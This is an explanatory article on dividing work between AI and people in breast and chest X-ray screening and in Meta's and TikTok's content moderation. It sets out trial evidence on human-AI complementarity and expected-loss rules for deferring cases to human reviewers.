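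Radiologists found one cancer for every eleven alerts, compared with about one for every 160 women screened in the programme. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the women concerned had cancer.

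Comparing the AI group with the control group is harder, because the radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI and could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the scans tagged as normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better zoom and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. As a result, the control group had a higher proportion of suspicious scans than the AI group.

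The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. To correct for the radiologists' choices, the researchers gave more weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group. The adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6% with a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. The share of women recalled was about the same in both groups.

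The correction goes in the right direction, and the result held up in several checks. But more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the correction, and Vara staff co-wrote the PRAIM study. MASAI's detection result is more reliable because assignment was random, but PRAIM covers more hospitals, more radiologists and five makes of scanner.

PRAIM also measured what radiologists gained by reading the 154,891 scans tagged as normal in the AI group. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 7,700 scans. The other 1,885 women had a false alarm. If both radiologists spent the average of 39 seconds on each scan, the reading alone took about 170 hours per cancer found.

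Those scans are quick to read, with a median time of 16 seconds, against 30 for scans with neither a tag nor an alert. MASAI's 44% probably overstates the hours saved, because most of the readings it removed were of scans with low scores.

### Reporting normal scans without a radiologist

Eisemann and colleagues used the same data to model what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have 57% fewer scans to read, and the AI group would still find 16.7% more cancers than the control group while recalling 15% fewer women. However, the model can only subtract cancers that radiologists found among the scans tagged as normal. Any that both the software and the radiologists missed will show up later as interval cancers.

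Vara can now sell this arrangement in Europe. On 2 September 2026 it announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes the certification as the first of its kind. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, at least one radiologist reads each of the remaining scans. That wording would allow programmes to drop the second reader for those scans too. Screening programmes also have their own rules, however. For example, the German guideline in force during PRAIM required two radiologists to read every mammogram.

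The certified system includes monitoring that sets the score threshold for each site and tracks changes in the scanners. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography software ran at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed adjusting. The software had no influence on patients' care in that study, but if it had been reporting normal scans on its own, a badly set threshold could have led it to clear scans that showed cancer, with no person reviewing them.

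The rules for chest X-rays differ by country. In the EU, Oxipit has a certificate for its program ChestLink to report normal chest X-rays autonomously. In the UK, this was still illegal in April 2026 because radiation rules require a human to sign off every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, 2026). In the US, the Food and Drug Administration gave its "breakthrough" designation to software that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, June 2026). The designation speeds up review but is not permission to sell, and the software assists radiologists rather than reporting autonomously, because a radiologist must check each draft.

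The best recent evidence on what such software misses comes from a silent trial, in which the software runs in the background while radiologists work as usual. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of this kind with 63,083 chest X-rays from five NHS hospital sites. The software classed 12,422 of them, or 20%, as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among these. That is about one in 400 of the X-rays the software would have cleared. The paper's own figure of 0.05% is lower because it is a share of all the X-rays, including the four fifths that radiologists would still have read.

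Even the error rate among cleared X-rays can mislead when disease is rare. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies. In one, from India, software cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays. Only one in 1,000 of the cleared X-rays was abnormal, but the software had missed a third of all the abnormal X-rays in the set (1,011 of 3,033). Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the one large study under real-world conditions was their own.

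Setting the software to miss very little makes it less useful. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software with sensitivity above 99% recognised only 28–67% of normal X-rays as normal. According to the news site AuntMinnie, ChestLink could have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays in a Danish study, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study.

The review by Vasilev and colleagues lists another 10 X-rays in that study that ChestLink cleared and radiologists considered abnormal. The abnormalities could have been minor, because "normal" has no agreed definition and some researchers count any harmless long-standing change as abnormal. Some patients may need a more detailed scan even if their X-ray looks clear. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss.

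Radiologists disagree about how good the software has to be. In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey reports a debate at a radiology conference in December 2025. One speaker wanted zero hallucinations and a clear legal framework before allowing autonomous reads. Another pointed out that pathologists don't recheck automated white blood cell counts. That comparison is weaker because "normal" is less clearly defined than a cell count. But nobody asks radiologists to make zero errors. Nash and colleagues would require the software to do at least as well as the professional standard for people who report chest X-rays, which seems fairer.

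Nash and colleagues worry that removing the easy scans would make radiologists' days more tiring, because only difficult cases would remain, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray could lose their sense of what one looks like. Trainees would have fewer chances to develop that sense. The suggested remedy is to mix some of the cleared X-rays back into radiologists' lists.

The same X-rays could serve as an audit sample if the hospital picked them at random. Hospitals now find many reporting errors when a second radiologist disagrees with the first, and that check disappears if no radiologist writes a report. The sample would have to be large. At one significant miss per 400 cleared X-rays, a radiologist who read 1,000 of them would expect to find two or three. Radiologists would need to read several thousand to notice reliably that the rate had doubled, which would use up some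 of the time the hospital had saved.

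## Division by priority in content moderation

Content moderators, like radiologists with a reordered worklist, take the most urgent cases first. Radiologists eventually read every scan, but a large platform receives far more posts than its staff can read, so moderators may never read the posts near the bottom of the queue.

In Facebook's early years, users reported posts and staff reviewed the reports one by one. Facebook (2020) announced that software would rank cases by importance instead of leaving them in chronological order. The software would also automatically remove more posts when it rated a violation as nearly certain.

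### From upload to queue

Suppose a teenager in Italy posts a photo of a classmate with a mocking caption. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of software that might stop it. Rate limits catch accounts that act too quickly to be human. Matching software looks for copies of posts that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule, and they can recognise some new violations. Because the photo is new and the account behaves normally, the AI models are the most likely of the three to catch it.

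Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that a model only makes a prediction about a post, and a separate system uses that prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. The software can miss small differences between posts. Meta gives the example of a false health claim whose headline someone has made true by changing two words. A person can easily spot the correction, but software may delete the true version along with the false one.

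Software acts alone more often under some rules than others. The table covers ordinary posts and comments that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, with percentages calculated from Meta's counts.

| Rule | Removals | Removed automatically | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
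| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All rules, including others | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

People made the other 19% of removals, or about 4.5 million. Excluding spam, which makes up nearly half of the total, people made about a third of removals. They made 85% of removals for bullying. The same caption can be a joke between friends or part of a campaign against someone, and software can't easily distinguish the two, so a person will probably need to review the classmate's photo.

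### What comes first

Meta ranks the queue by severity (the risk of harm), virality (how quickly people are sharing the post) and the likelihood that the post breaks the rules, but doesn't say how it weights them. One simple method would be to multiply the three factors, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Post | Severity, 1 to 10 | Expected views in the next hour | Chance that it breaks a rule | Priority |
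|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Threat against a named person | 10 | 2,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Nude photo | 2 | 500 | 90% | 900 |
| Mocking photo of a classmate | 3 | 20 | 60% | 36 |

The photo comes last, although it is twice as likely to break a rule as the threat is. This order is reasonable for a reviewer who has time for only one post. But if posts with higher scores keep arriving faster than reviewers can clear them, nobody will ever review the photo. Meta mentions no time limit in its account of the ranking like the one Baltruschat and colleagues tested for X-rays.

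Ranking by spread also suits some harms better than others. A false rumour does more damage the more people see it, but twenty views can be enough to hurt the classmate if the viewers are all in her year at school. Because the third factor comes from a model, a harmful post will also sink in the queue if the model wrongly rates it as harmless.

### When a user reports the post

Even if the classmate reports the photo, a person may never read her report. Meta gives two reasons for not having staff read reports in order. Reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on reported posts, many of them mild or clearly harmless, which left too little time for the most dangerous posts. Many of their decisions also did little to improve the software.

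The first reason is good if reviewers are scarce, but acting on it leaves people like the classmate with little help. Facebook acknowledged in 2020 that its staff would be less likely to review reports of low-severity posts that few people were seeing. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that some reports were still going unreviewed three years after the pandemic, which Facebook had originally blamed.

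In January 2025 Meta decided to aim its automatic detection at serious violations such as terrorism and drugs, and to review less serious ones only when a user reports them, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. So the photo may need a report to be reviewed at all, and even then it ranks low.

Users in the EU can bypass the queue by reporting a post as illegal instead of as a breach of Facebook's rules. Meta states that people process all of these notices, though duplicates get the original decision. Facebook received about 654,000 notices in the first half of 2025, and the median time to act on one was 9.2 hours. If the caption is defamatory, the classmate would do better to report it as illegal.

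### The reviewer and the appeal

According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each human reviewer gets an individual queue. Posts that depend on context go to reviewers who know the language and the subject, and these reviewers can pass the hardest cases to specialists. In the first half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram had 343 reviewers for Italian, three for Estonian and one for Maltese.

The reviewer decides that the photo is bullying, removes it and records which rule it broke. Meta then uses her decision to train its models. These training examples come mostly from posts that software or users flagged, so if a model wrongly clears a certain kind of insult with high confidence and nobody reports it, no reviewer will label it and the model won't learn to catch it.

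Audit samples can fill that gap. Meta regularly checks random samples of decisions by both its software and its reviewers. It also runs a silent trial of new software, as the NHS hospitals did with their X-ray software, in which reviewers judge the program's decisions on current posts. After launch, Meta tracks how many users appeal and how many of them win.

The teenager can appeal too. In the procedure that Meta's *Appealed content* set out in 2022, a second reviewer looks at the post. If that reviewer agrees with the removal, the post stays down. Otherwise, a third reviewer makes the final decision. The teenager therefore gets his post back only if both reviewers side with him. If the removal was wrong and each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of recognising that, he will succeed 64% of the time.

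An advantage of the rule is that it rarely restores a harmful post. With the same 80% accuracy, it would do so in 4% of appeals against correct removals. But software also decides some appeals, and Meta warned that it might not review every appeal in busy periods. In the first half of 2025, the median appeal on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for notices of illegal content that people process. The difference could mean that software handles many appeals, but simpler cases or a shorter queue could also explain it.

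Users won back 35 posts for every 100 appeals against removals. The rate was highest for categories such as nudity, where software did most of the moderation, and much lower for bullying and threats. This is weak evidence that people make fewer mistakes than software, because the rate for spam was only 27% even though spam removals were almost entirely automatic. Some mistakes are also easier to catch on appeal than others. A second reviewer can see that a supposed nude is a painting, but will find a mocking caption as ambiguous as the first reviewer did.

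People who report posts have less success when they challenge a decision. Facebook received 1.9 million complaints from users whose reports it had rejected, and it removed the post in about 190,000 cases, or 10%. This partly supports Meta's view that many reports concern harmless posts. Even so, those 190,000 posts would have stayed up if the users had not complained.

### Language models take over the queue

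In 2026 Meta began to hand the unclear cases to software too. It had already reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that large language models were better than both its existing software and its reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would bring such systems to all its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Accenture was one of the companies that had supplied reviewers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

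Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives examples of the work that people still do. They write the rules, train the models and measure the models' performance. They also make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account and report users to the police when the law requires it. The examples do not include appeals over a single photo, such as the teenager's.

Meta then moved faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta planned to have AI handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the target above 90%. These figures are for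 review requests rather than jobs, although the headline of Hutchinson's article on the same story refers to AI replacing 90% of the staff.

Meta is also cutting jobs, starting with contractors, by not renewing some of their companies' contracts. In May it announced 8,000 layoffs among its own employees, including people on the integrity teams that deal with abuse of its platforms, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

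Reviewers still receive about 50 of every 100 posts that would once have gone to them, and for some types of content they will receive fewer than ten. The argument for this is that language models should interpret context, satire and new slang better than the older software did, in which case many posts that used to be unclear would no longer need a person. But reviewers who see fewer posts also produce fewer decisions for training later models.

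Informants told the Financial Times that Meta's main motive is to save money. The change should save billions of dollars, which would help pay for the company's investments in AI. Meta denies this and says it wants better moderation.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta's evidence for better moderation is mainly two averages from its tests, in which the language models made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations.

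Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 of them rightly and 10 wrongly. This is close to Meta's estimate that more than 90% of Facebook's removals in late 2025 were correct, whether made by software or people. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the language models would remove 99 posts rightly and about nine wrongly, and the share of wrongful removals would fall from 10% to about 8%. The language models would therefore make fewer errors of both kinds, wrongful removals and missed violations.

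When a model outperforms human reviewers, how impressive that is depends on which reviewers it beats. Contractors with a long queue are easier to outperform than specialists with plenty of time. Before launch, Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", but the model only has to do better than the current methods. The result also depends on which posts are sampled. A random sample would contain mostly easy cases, while a sample from the review queue would contain many hard ones, so a model could beat reviewers on the random sample and still do worse than them on posts from the queue.

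Someone also had to decide which answers in the test were correct. Meta trained the language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If reviewers with the same training also decided the correct answers, a model's answer could be counted as correct when it repeated those reviewers' errors.

Averages can hide large differences between languages. Meta's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but that doesn't show how accurate they are in each one. Its older software already performed unevenly. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored 5.9% of the posts this software had removed in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Italian had 343 reviewers and Slovenian only 13, so having more reviewers doesn't seem to have been enough to prevent the gap. Some of it may come from differences in how often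 users appeal. Still, figures by language for the new models would be more useful to an Italian user than a worldwide average.

The averages also don't measure how serious the mistakes were. A model could make 13% fewer mistakes by correctly leaving up more holiday photos, while missing more threats. Its mistakes could also be rarer but larger, because a software fault affects every post the model handles, whereas a reviewer who misunderstands a rule affects only the posts in her queue. At the end of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

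Meta's individual results in March were much better than its average. One system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. If the average gain across all the tests is only 10% more violations caught and 13% fewer mistakes, the models probably did little better than people in some other areas, and perhaps worse.

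It is also unclear which model produced the two averages. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The averages were already public in June, when the Financial Times reported the switch, and Meta presented the same numbers in November as its latest results. They may therefore not show how well Muse Spark performs.

### What the staff and the Oversight Board said

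In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was a mess. According to Harrison Dupré's summary of their accounts, some teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem found that they no longer existed. The employees said that the AI has trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removes posts that it should leave up. They also said that users now find it harder to get such mistakes fixed, even if they know someone at Meta.

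Employees had raised similar concerns in June, saying that Meta was moving too fast and had too few ways to measure how the models performed. Meta rejected that criticism. In November, it responded to the Guardian by citing the two averages and noting that users can appeal.

The employees were anonymous, gave no error rates and may have feared for their jobs. Someone who handles complaints will also see far more of the model's failures than its successes. But the employees are well placed to know how many colleagues are left and whether anyone answers when a case goes wrong, and Meta's test averages don't measure either. Both accounts could be true, since the models could be better than people on average and still do badly on satire in Italian, while the people who used to fix such mistakes have left.

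The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its hardest decisions, had asked in March for evidence that would help settle this. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possibility that the new models would remove fewer harmless posts, work better in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also wanted regular audits of how the models perform in actual use. They urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

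Publishing results by language and type of violation would answer much of the staff's criticism, provided that people had checked the sample. That condition is getting harder to meet because Meta also plans to use AI to help measure the prevalence of harmful content. Such measurements depend heavily on who labels the sample. When Meta changed its reviewers' training and procedures in late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and the company attributed the apparent rise to those changes. If similar models both moderate posts and label the sample, violations that they can't recognise could remain on the platform without being counted.

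### TikTok

TikTok had already automated most of its removals before Meta's shift. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Facebook's share a year earlier was 81%, although the two companies count different things. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024.

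TikTok also publishes a worldwide figure. Automated systems detected 97.4% of violations in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Software found these videos first, but a person may still have decided what to do with them, so the European figure is the better guide to how much TikTok leaves to software.

Neither figure measures how much work people do. The remaining 5.9% of European removals comes to about 6.1 million, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators presumably judge many more videos and leave most of them up, but removal counts don't include those decisions.

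TikTok's reported error rates are low but could still mean millions of wrongful removals. According to Social Media Today, TikTok stated that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 had been "confirmed as correct". If the other 2.4% were wrong, and the rate stayed the same in the first half of 2026, software wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in those six months. Worldwide, TikTok restored 6.3 million videos after appeals in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.3% of the videos it removed in that period. Some users never appeal, so the number of wrongful removals could be higher.

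It is hard to tell whether TikTok's accuracy is rising or falling. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy in the EU for the first half of 2025, but that figure covered 27.8 million removals, about a quarter of the number it reported a year later. Such a large increase probably reflects a change in what the company counts. In its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025), TikTok said that it too was testing large language models in moderation.

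## When a case should go to a person

Even as platforms automate more of their moderation, there is an argument for pairing people with models. It rests on three premises:

1. People and models make their mistakes on different cases.
2. When the two disagree, the reviewer can tell which of them is right.
3. The mistakes that review prevents cost more than the review.

If the first two are true, the pair can achieve complementarity, which means that the person and model together do better than either would alone. This is harder than beating the person alone. A reviewer who copied a better model on every case would improve on her own results but not on the model's.

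Suppose a person and a model each judge the same 100 cases, with these invented results.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model right | 79 | 11 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The person is right in six of the ten cases that the model gets wrong, so a reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would get 96 of the 100 cases right. But the person and the model disagree on 17 cases, and the model is right in 11 of those. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each disagreement would get 87 or 88 cases right, fewer than the model's 90. To beat the model, a reviewer has to pick the right side in at least 12 of the 17.

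### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professional radiologists know things that an AI doesn't, and whether they can combine that knowledge with the AI's predictions. The latest revision (2026) covers 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists estimated how likely each patient was to have certain conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. Most radiologists read each patient's X-ray once, but 68 read the same X-rays with and without the AI.

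Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert that uses only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, it scored 0.85. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the unaided radiologists' estimates scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added useful information. Some of that information came from the clinical history, which brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answer.

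The radiologists did not achieve this gain themselves. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the correct answer, and made them about 4% slower. The predictions made their estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist would have been confident, without the AI, that the patient was healthy.

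Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but that alone can't explain the harm, because a small move in the right direction still brings an estimate closer to the truth. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is 40%. Because 40% is higher than the share of patients who have the disease, she takes it as fresh evidence of disease and raises her estimate. She should probably lower it, because the AI's prediction from the same shadow is lower than hers. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although using both sources correctly would have lowered them.

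Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of this second error in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, the effect of AI advice depends on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's.

The participants were working professionals, and some were paid for accuracy, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But they were new to this AI and had seen only fifty examples of its output beforehand. Results also differed between people, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. MASAI's 29% rise in detected cancers suggests AI advice can accompany large gains in practice, but the trial didn't measure how the software would have done alone, so it can't show complementarity.

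### The same comparison across many tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both where people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can spot the AI's mistakes, while people who are worse at it override too many correct answers.

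Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, which make results from different tasks comparable. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
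| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row of the 2026 analysis rests on far less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the analysis's 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on what the AI did alone.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Results varied enormously between experiments, and AI agents found and read the papers, while the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Choosing the better solo performer after seeing the scores also slightly favours the solo side, because that performer may have been lucky. Still, two sets of studies with little overlap both point to a loss, so a service that pairs a person with a stronger model should expect one until its own tests show otherwise.

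Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, as Vanguard's advisers and algorithm do. They treat this as an idea to test, since those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Five ways to divide fact-checking

In their work on allocation and assistance, Agarwal and colleagues compared several designs on the same task. Members of an online panel judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in July 2024, and it had no internet access. It gave each statement a calibrated probability *x* of being true.

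In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability, *x*. This showed how often people were right at each value of *x*. When *x* was 0.5, the AI could only guess, but people were right 62% of the time. They beat the AI only when *x* was between about 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI.

The researchers used these results to predict how well different designs would work, then tested five of the designs on 2,000 new participants. The table also shows the AI's accuracy on its own.

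| Design | Correct |
|---|---:|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

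People who saw the AI's probability did better than people who didn't, but worse than the AI alone, the same pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people worked better than using either alone. Showing people the AI's probability in those remaining cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Unlike the radiologists, these participants gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight, but they were far too sure of their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to it.

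The August 2026 revision of the paper estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would get 86.4% of the statements right on its own with web search. If people made every decision while seeing the model's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of statements between people and the model would raise it to 86.7%. People would then decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but on most of those they would be only slightly more accurate than the model.

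This is a calculation rather than a new experiment, and it assumes that people respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. It also probably understates Sol's accuracy, since 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. The direction of the result is still plausible, because people in 2024 could search the web and the AI could not. Once the model can search too, people have less to add.

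### The best case for each design

Assistance is the better choice where a person has to decide every case, as British rules require for X-ray reports. The alternative there is an unaided person, and in the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points compared with working unaided. Assistance also suits tasks that people do better than the model. Its greatest advantage is that a person can still catch the model's most confident mistakes.

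Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, the best division of work would give many more patients to a radiologist with AI. Teaching radiologists to do this might improve results further, but nobody in that experiment tried.

Allocation doesn't depend on that skill, because nobody has to weigh the model's advice against their own judgment. It also saves time. Agarwal and colleagues used their data on one condition, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), to calculate who should read which X-rays. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. That division would reduce the losses from wrong decisions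 and save about $4.90 per patient, compared with having an unaided radiologist read everything.

Where a service is allowed to automate decisions, this evidence favours allocation, provided the model's confidence is reliable. In both studies, the researchers could check that reliability because they had correct answers for every case. A service cannot check it if it never reviews its automatic decisions.

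### The deferral rule

Under allocation, the service needs a rule for which cases the model should defer to a person. It can derive one by comparing the expected loss if the model decides with the expected loss if a person does. Let *p* be the model's chance of getting the case wrong, *q* the person's chance of getting it wrong, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of the review.

- If the model decides, the expected loss is *p* × *L*.
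- If the person decides, the expected loss is *q* × *L*, plus the cost *c* of the review.

Deferral is worthwhile when the first amount is larger than the second, which gives:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

A case should go to a person when replacing the model's decision with a person's would reduce the expected loss from errors by more than the review costs.

One kind of error is often worse than the other. The radiologists' decisions implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a miss. Suppose a miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm $500, and the model estimates a 20% chance of disease. Calling the scan normal has an expected loss of $200, and calling it abnormal has one of $400, so the model would call it normal. If a radiologist's expected loss on scans like this is $120, a $10 review would reduce the expected loss by $80, so the scan should go to her.

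Under this rule, a model's uncertainty isn't a sufficient reason to involve a person. If a caption is so ambiguous that the model has a 50% chance of misjudging it, and a moderator would do no better, paying her to read it achieves nothing. But a case the model classifies with 98% confidence may be worth reviewing if an error would be disastrous and a person would almost certainly catch it.

*q* is hard to estimate. A service can measure it by having reviewers judge cases whose correct answer it has already established, for instance through a panel of specialists. It has to do this separately for different kinds of case, because a reviewer's average error rate is a poor estimate of their error rate on the difficult cases the model passes on.

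### Five cases and two slots

The rule above assumes that the service can buy as many reviews as it wants for *c* each. Usually, it has a fixed staff whose salaries it pays anyway. Reviewing one case then means not reviewing another, so *c* becomes the value of the most useful review the staff would otherwise have done.

Suppose five cases are waiting and the reviewers have time for two. The numbers are invented.

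| Case | Model's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Cost of an error | Saving from review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 45% | 40% | $100 | $5 |
| B | 30% | 10% | $100 | $20 |
| C | 10% | 4% | $500 | $30 |
| D | 20% | 5% | $100 | $15 |
| E | 2% | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |

If the model decided all five cases, the expected loss would be $165. The service should send B and C to its reviewers, which reduces the expected loss to $115. The loss would be $140 if it instead sent the two cases where the model's confidence is lowest, A and B, and $125 if it sent the two with the highest stakes, C and E.

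With two slots, the best case left out is D, and reviewing it would have saved $15. That $15 is the opportunity cost of each slot and the most the service should pay for a third. If the service could hire any number of reviewers at $12 per case, it would have D reviewed too, because the $15 saved is more than the $12 spent.

The price of a slot changes whenever a new case arrives. If a sixth case would save $25, it should take B's slot, and the cost of reviewing it is the $20 that B would have saved. On a day with many serious cases, the price could rise above $30, and then even C would go to the model. So the same post may need a human decision on a quiet day but not on a busy one. If some reviews take longer than others, the service should compare cases by savings per minute of review.

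Meta ranks posts by severity, spread and likelihood of a violation. That ranking comes close to this rule if posts stay up while they wait for review, because the likelihood of a violation is then the chance that leaving the post up is wrong. However, it leaves out how likely the reviewer is to be wrong. A borderline joke could rank above a clear threat because it is spreading faster, even if reviewers are hardly better than chance at judging such jokes.

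### When deferral lengthens a queue

In the example, all five cases are there at the start. On a social media platform, new posts keep arriving, and each post in the queue delays review of the ones behind it, which can do harm while they wait. The deferral rule in Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) accounts for this delay.

In their model, the software first keeps or removes a new post, whichever has the lower expected loss for that type of post. It then decides whether to send the post to reviewers. Reviewers are assumed to judge every post correctly, so *q* is zero, and they reverse the software's decision if it was wrong. Without a review, the expected loss builds up for as long as the post would attract views.

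The software multiplies a post's expected loss per period by its lifetime to get the most that a review could save. It scales that number down and adds the post to the queue if the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. For example, if a post has an expected loss of 0.5 per hour and a lifetime of 100 hours, a review could save up to 50. With a scaling factor of 0.1, this becomes 5, so the post joins the queue if no more than five posts of its type are waiting. A post with twice the expected loss and the same lifetime would join if no more than ten were waiting.

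The bar for human review rises as the queue grows and falls as reviewers catch up. A fixed score threshold either sends reviewers too many cases at busy times or leaves them idle at quiet ones.

### Errors that nobody reviews

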